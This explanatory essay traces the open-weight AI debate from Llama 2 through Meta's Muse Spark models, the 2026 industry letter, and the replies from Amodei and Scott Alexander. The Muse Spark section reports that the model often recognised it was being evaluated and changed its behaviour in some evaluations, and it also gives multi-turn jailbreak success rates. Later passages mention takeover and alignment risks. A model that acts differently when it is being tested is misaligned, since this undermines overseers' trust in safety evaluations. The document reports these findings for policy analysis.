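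These conclusions are compatible, because one is mostly about future models and the other about those of 2023. The two groups disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues' findings suggest that governments should not restrict open models because of harms that nobody has measured. Seger and colleagues gave more weight to the fact that a release is permanent, which favours caution even before the harms have been measured. The argument for caution gets stronger as the harm that a single mistake could do increases.

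OpenAI tried to measure the risk before releasing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned the model for misuse to see how much it could add to biological and cyber threats. They judged the marginal risk to be small, partly because other open models were already about as capable. They also called their estimate "noisy". Most of their tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones, and they could not give every comparison model the same training. OpenAI was also assessing a release it wanted to make. Even so, testing a deliberately altered model is a clear improvement on 2023, when Meta red-teamed only its chat models, in the form it released them.

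The same researchers identified a problem with relying on marginal risk alone. Each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level of risk without any single release looking reckless. They recommended considering absolute risk as well. The same problem weakens Manning's defence of the first LLaMA, which was that a better open model, Falcon, had since appeared, because every developer in the series could say something similar.

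Closed models are also an awkward baseline for judging the risks of open ones. Open models have tended to be 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, so a new open model rarely does anything that no model has done before. But an open model with the same abilities as a closed one can still add risk, because nobody can stop people from abusing it.

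More than three years after Llama 2, most people in the debate accept that open models should be compared with existing tools and closed models, but few have done this properly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically. It adds that a comparison made on release day can go out of date as people fine-tune the model, and it recommends setting conditions that would trigger a new one.

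### How people used the statement

The statement had little influence on this debate. Reporters quoted it in the week of the release, usually as a sign of industry support for Meta. ITPro's *Meta's Llama 2 is the 'first' free ChatGPT competitor* printed all three sentences right after a commentator's joke about the user limit. Heath, unusually, checked the statement's wording against the licence. There is little sign that later policy papers cited the statement, which is understandable because it contains no proposals or evidence.

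Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the broader *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. It does not mention Meta, Llama or the July statement, but it addresses the objection that Meta's supporters had left out, which is that people can abuse open models. Its signers acknowledged this risk, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned governments that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

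More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's statement. Two of the 82 names displayed on its page are also on Meta's list: Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face and John Borthwick of the investment firm Betaworks. Some people evidently found it easier to support openness in general than Meta's version of it. LeCun and Andrew Ng, who are not on Meta's list, signed Mozilla's statement, as did Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which had objected to Llama 2's licence.

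Mozilla's signers said they had "sometimes divergent" views on how developers should manage and release open models. Accepting these differences made a wide coalition possible, but Mozilla's statement, like Meta's, did not address whether any model would be too dangerous to release.

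## Meta's changes of course and the 2026 letter

For two years after Llama 2, Meta kept releasing the weights of its main language models and defended the practice to governments. In February 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on models with widely available weights. Meta argued for open release in its March submission. In July the agency concluded that it lacked the evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks instead.

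Zuckerberg gave Meta's reasons in an essay of 23 July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed versions of Unix. He expected open models to be safer because more people could examine them, and he doubted that closing them would keep them from China, which could steal the files. He also wrote that openness served Meta's own interests, because the company did not want to depend on a competitor's models and did not make its money by selling access to its own. The policy might therefore change if Meta began to sell access.

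The essay came out with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Llama 2's licence had prohibited developers from using the model's outputs to improve other models. The Llama 3.1 licence allowed this, as long as developers put "Llama" in the new model's name.

Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. In an April 2024 interview, he said Meta would stop if a model gained a capability that made release irresponsible. He gave this reservation more weight in a July 2025 memo on "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Clegg had made much the same concession in 2023, but he was discussing distant systems, while Zuckerberg was discussing what Meta was now trying to build.

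Alexandr Wang had just arrived to lead that work as chief AI officer. The job gave him a great deal of say in what Meta released, which he had not had when he signed the 2023 statement as head of Scale AI. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each advanced model a risk level. The chief AI officer must then approve any deployment, open or closed. The director works under the chief AI officer, so the executive responsible for Meta's progress in AI also supervises the assessment of its dangers.

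### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model since hiring Wang, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. Fortune (2026) described it as "at least for the moment, primarily an in-house tool". Wang reportedly said that safety checks had shown the model was unsuitable for open release.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives the results of those checks. Meta assessed three kinds of catastrophic risk and rated two, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, "moderate or lower". In CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4%, against 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta rated the third, chemical and biological risk, "high" before safeguards. This rating meant that Meta's testers found the model capable enough that they could not rule out a material contribution to an attack, not that they had shown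 it could help someone build a weapon.

Meta brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" with three safeguards. It made the model refuse dangerous requests, set up ways to detect and deter persistent abusers, and monitored use over longer periods. The deployed system refused 98.0% of requests in a biology test and 99.4% in a test about chemical agents, more than any competing model Meta tested.

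An open release would undo most of this, because Meta could not watch for abuse and users could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Meta had assessed the model only for use in its own assistant, Meta AI. The "high" rating was therefore a good reason not to publish the weights in April.

Some of Meta's other results make the case less clear. Its testers also compared Muse Spark with three open models, which they did not name, on "bottlenecks" for chemical and biological threats. Higher scores mean more dangerous ability:

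| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

A model that anyone could already download did slightly better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on execution. Releasing Muse Spark might have added little marginal risk in biology and rather more in chemistry. Meta rated the model's absolute capabilities, which is the more cautious standard.

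The tests also had limits. Apollo Research, an independent tester, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being evaluated more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, though none of those three were about dangerous capabilities. Jailbreak attempts by another language model that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

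### The letter of July 2026

Meanwhile, open models were catching up elsewhere. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, and press reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Technology companies responded with a joint letter dated 24 July. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the first version and lists 25 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same date and text but lists 273.

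The signers made three economic arguments. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They create competition among model developers and among cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies. Customers who hold the weights can also control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. All three arguments are more specific than the 2023 signers' claim that openness gives everyone "a stake", and they are convincing for ordinary business uses.

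The signers admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights once they are released and modified versions are hard to trace. They gave two reasons for accepting these risks. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses and practise their responses. Closed models can also fail, be stolen or be abused in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

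The second reason is a sound warning against trusting closed models blindly. But neither reason shows that every model should be open. For example, defenders could get a dangerous model through a gated release. The signers argued against banning open weights but said little about less drastic measures, such as compulsory tests. They also asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" without saying when a restriction would be timely.

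| | 2023 statement | 2026 letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signers | 99 individuals, 31 of them academics | 273 organisations, mostly companies and no universities |
| Length | 41 words | Just under 1,000 words |
| What they supported | "Open innovation" and "today's Llama models" | Open-weight models in general, with a definition |
| Admission of risk | None | Yes, including the loss of control after release |
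| Requests to government | None | More computing power for start-ups and researchers; investment in shared datasets and tools; no premature restrictions on open models; no sweeping restrictions on distillation |

At least 14 organisations that had a signatory in 2023 also signed the 2026 letter: AMD, Andreessen Horowitz, Databricks, DoorDash, Dropbox, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA, Replit, Scale AI, Together AI, Y Combinator and Zoom. Six of them were among the first 25. Others, including Shopify, Qualcomm and Accenture, did not sign.

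Companies signed the 2026 letter themselves, committing to requests that would affect their business, whereas a chief executive could sign the 2023 statement as an individual. Many of the companies had commercial reasons to sign. Cloud companies and chipmakers earn money when customers run their own models, and start-ups save money when they do not have to pay for closed ones.

OpenAI and Google also signed, although both keep their best models closed. Like the 2023 statement, the letter supports openness without requiring signers to release anything. Its signers said they oppose a ban, so it is better evidence of companies' opposition than the 2023 statement, but it does not show that they think the most capable models should be open.

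The letter does not mention China, even though Chinese models had prompted it. The signers wrote about American leadership, and they included European companies such as Mistral, SAP and Siemens. Their request about restrictions would still apply to Chinese models. Zuckerberg was more direct in August. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as doubting that restricting access to foreign open models would be "an effective solution".

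### Distillation

The signers devoted a paragraph to defending distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. They called it a widely used and legitimate technique, and asked policymakers to deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" through targeted laws and contracts.

By signing the 2026 letter, Meta defended distillation, a technique it had restricted three years earlier in Llama 2's licence. It had already changed those terms with Llama 3.1. According to Nolan, Meta also used distillation itself, training its small Muse Glimmer models from Muse Spark.

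A company does not contradict itself by distilling its own model while objecting when a competitor copies it. Deciding which cases are wrong is harder. Developers of closed models often prohibit distillation in their terms of service, but a breach of contract is not necessarily a crime, and the signers did not explain what they meant by "unlawful".

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

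Amodei argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not address either of his main fears. The first was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret, so it would not matter whether American businesses used it or whether its weights were public. The second was that criminals or terrorists would misuse a powerful model, or that the model itself would have serious alignment problems, meaning it would act against its developers' intentions. Amodei thought open weights might make this worse, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But the ban would apply to legitimate American companies, which he thought were unlikely to be the ones making weapons.

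In place of a ban he proposed three measures:

- stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and act against smuggling;
- deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said lets Chinese developers get more out of limited computing power;
- require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

Amodei said smaller models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt from the tests. Testing would have to be global to be effective, and he believed China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it had an interest in doing so too.

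He agreed with the letter's signers about access, competition and customer control, but did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Software defenders can often send out a repair within days, so what works for software may not work for disease.

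This is the most important disagreement between Amodei and the signers, and he was right that neither side should assume the answer. But a testing rule would be harder for open models to pass. A closed model could pass with the help of monitoring and account bans, as Muse Spark did, while an open model would have to be acceptable without them, even after users had fine-tuned it. For the most dangerous capabilities, compulsory testing could amount to a ban on open release. That may be justified, but it would mean that Amodei's support for open models depends on what they can do. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with cheap open ones, so it too has a commercial interest in the rules.

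### Alexander's case for waiting

In August the blogger Scott Alexander, who often writes about the dangers of advanced AI, explained why he was neutral. He called Amodei's statement ambiguous in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He doubted that open weights could last but did not want to campaign against them.

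Alexander distinguished between two dangers. One is that a superintelligent AI takes over, possibly without visible warning, so people have to prepare in advance. He thought open models added little to this danger as long as they remained about six months behind the best closed ones. If developers had learned to make closed models safe by the time open models caught up, the closed models could help prepare for the open ones.

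The other danger is that people misuse open models for hacking or terrorism. He expected smaller disasters to come first. Governments tend to resist precautions against a future threat and then react strongly once something has happened, so an expensive hack or a minor biological attack would probably lead to a ban anyway. Campaigning earlier would use up the safety movement's political influence and probably fail. He also valued open weights because they let people own their AI instead of depending on a company's rules, and he thought supporters deserved a chance to show that defenders could keep up.

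He himself raised the best-known difficulty, that biological attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that models might go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous before anyone attempted an attack. He considered this possible but less likely, and expected hacking to attract attention first.

A ban after the first disaster would stop new releases but would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Waiting is therefore reasonable for harms that grow gradually, such as fraud and most hacking. It is much riskier for biology, where the model used in the first serious attack might still be available for the second.

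### Muse Spark Open

Meta was already moving back towards open releases. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay promising to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks other people discussed. He also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, which would be a check on Wang's decisions.

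The promise did not cover every new model. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, more than 11 times that of the largest Llama 2 model. Only 42 billion of them are active at a time, so it takes less computing power to run. Meta's engineers ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory.

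*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that in Meta's own tests, the model was well ahead of other American open models but behind Chinese ones at coding. It scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, against 85 for Kimi K3. On a test of choosing and using software tools, it scored 89.2 and beat every competitor Meta listed.

Meta said that it had given the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model had met the release thresholds in its internal framework. It published detailed results in a model card, with a full evaluation report to follow.

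The announcement does not explain how Meta dealt with the main obstacle from April, which was that two of its three safeguards depended on watching users. More safety training cannot replace those safeguards if users can remove it. The useful test is to deliberately fine-tune the model for misuse, as OpenAI's researchers did before the release of gpt-oss. The announcement mentions neither such a test nor a review by the board. Stronger open models had appeared since April, so the marginal risk may have fallen, but Meta did not give that as its reason. Because nobody can recall the weights, the full report would have been more useful before the release than after it.

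The new licence is free for developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software. According to Riley, it has these limits:

- a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months;
- products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open";
- nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

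Llama 2's limit of 700 million users affected a handful of giant companies. The new limit affects much smaller firms, but only if they sell access to the model. Meta now has its own API, so those firms compete with it. The restrictions on use would still disqualify the model under the Open Source Definition. But Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

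Meta kept its newest model, Muse Wonder, closed. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Wang still expected open models to dominate the field and wanted the United States to lead their development. He also expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed that.
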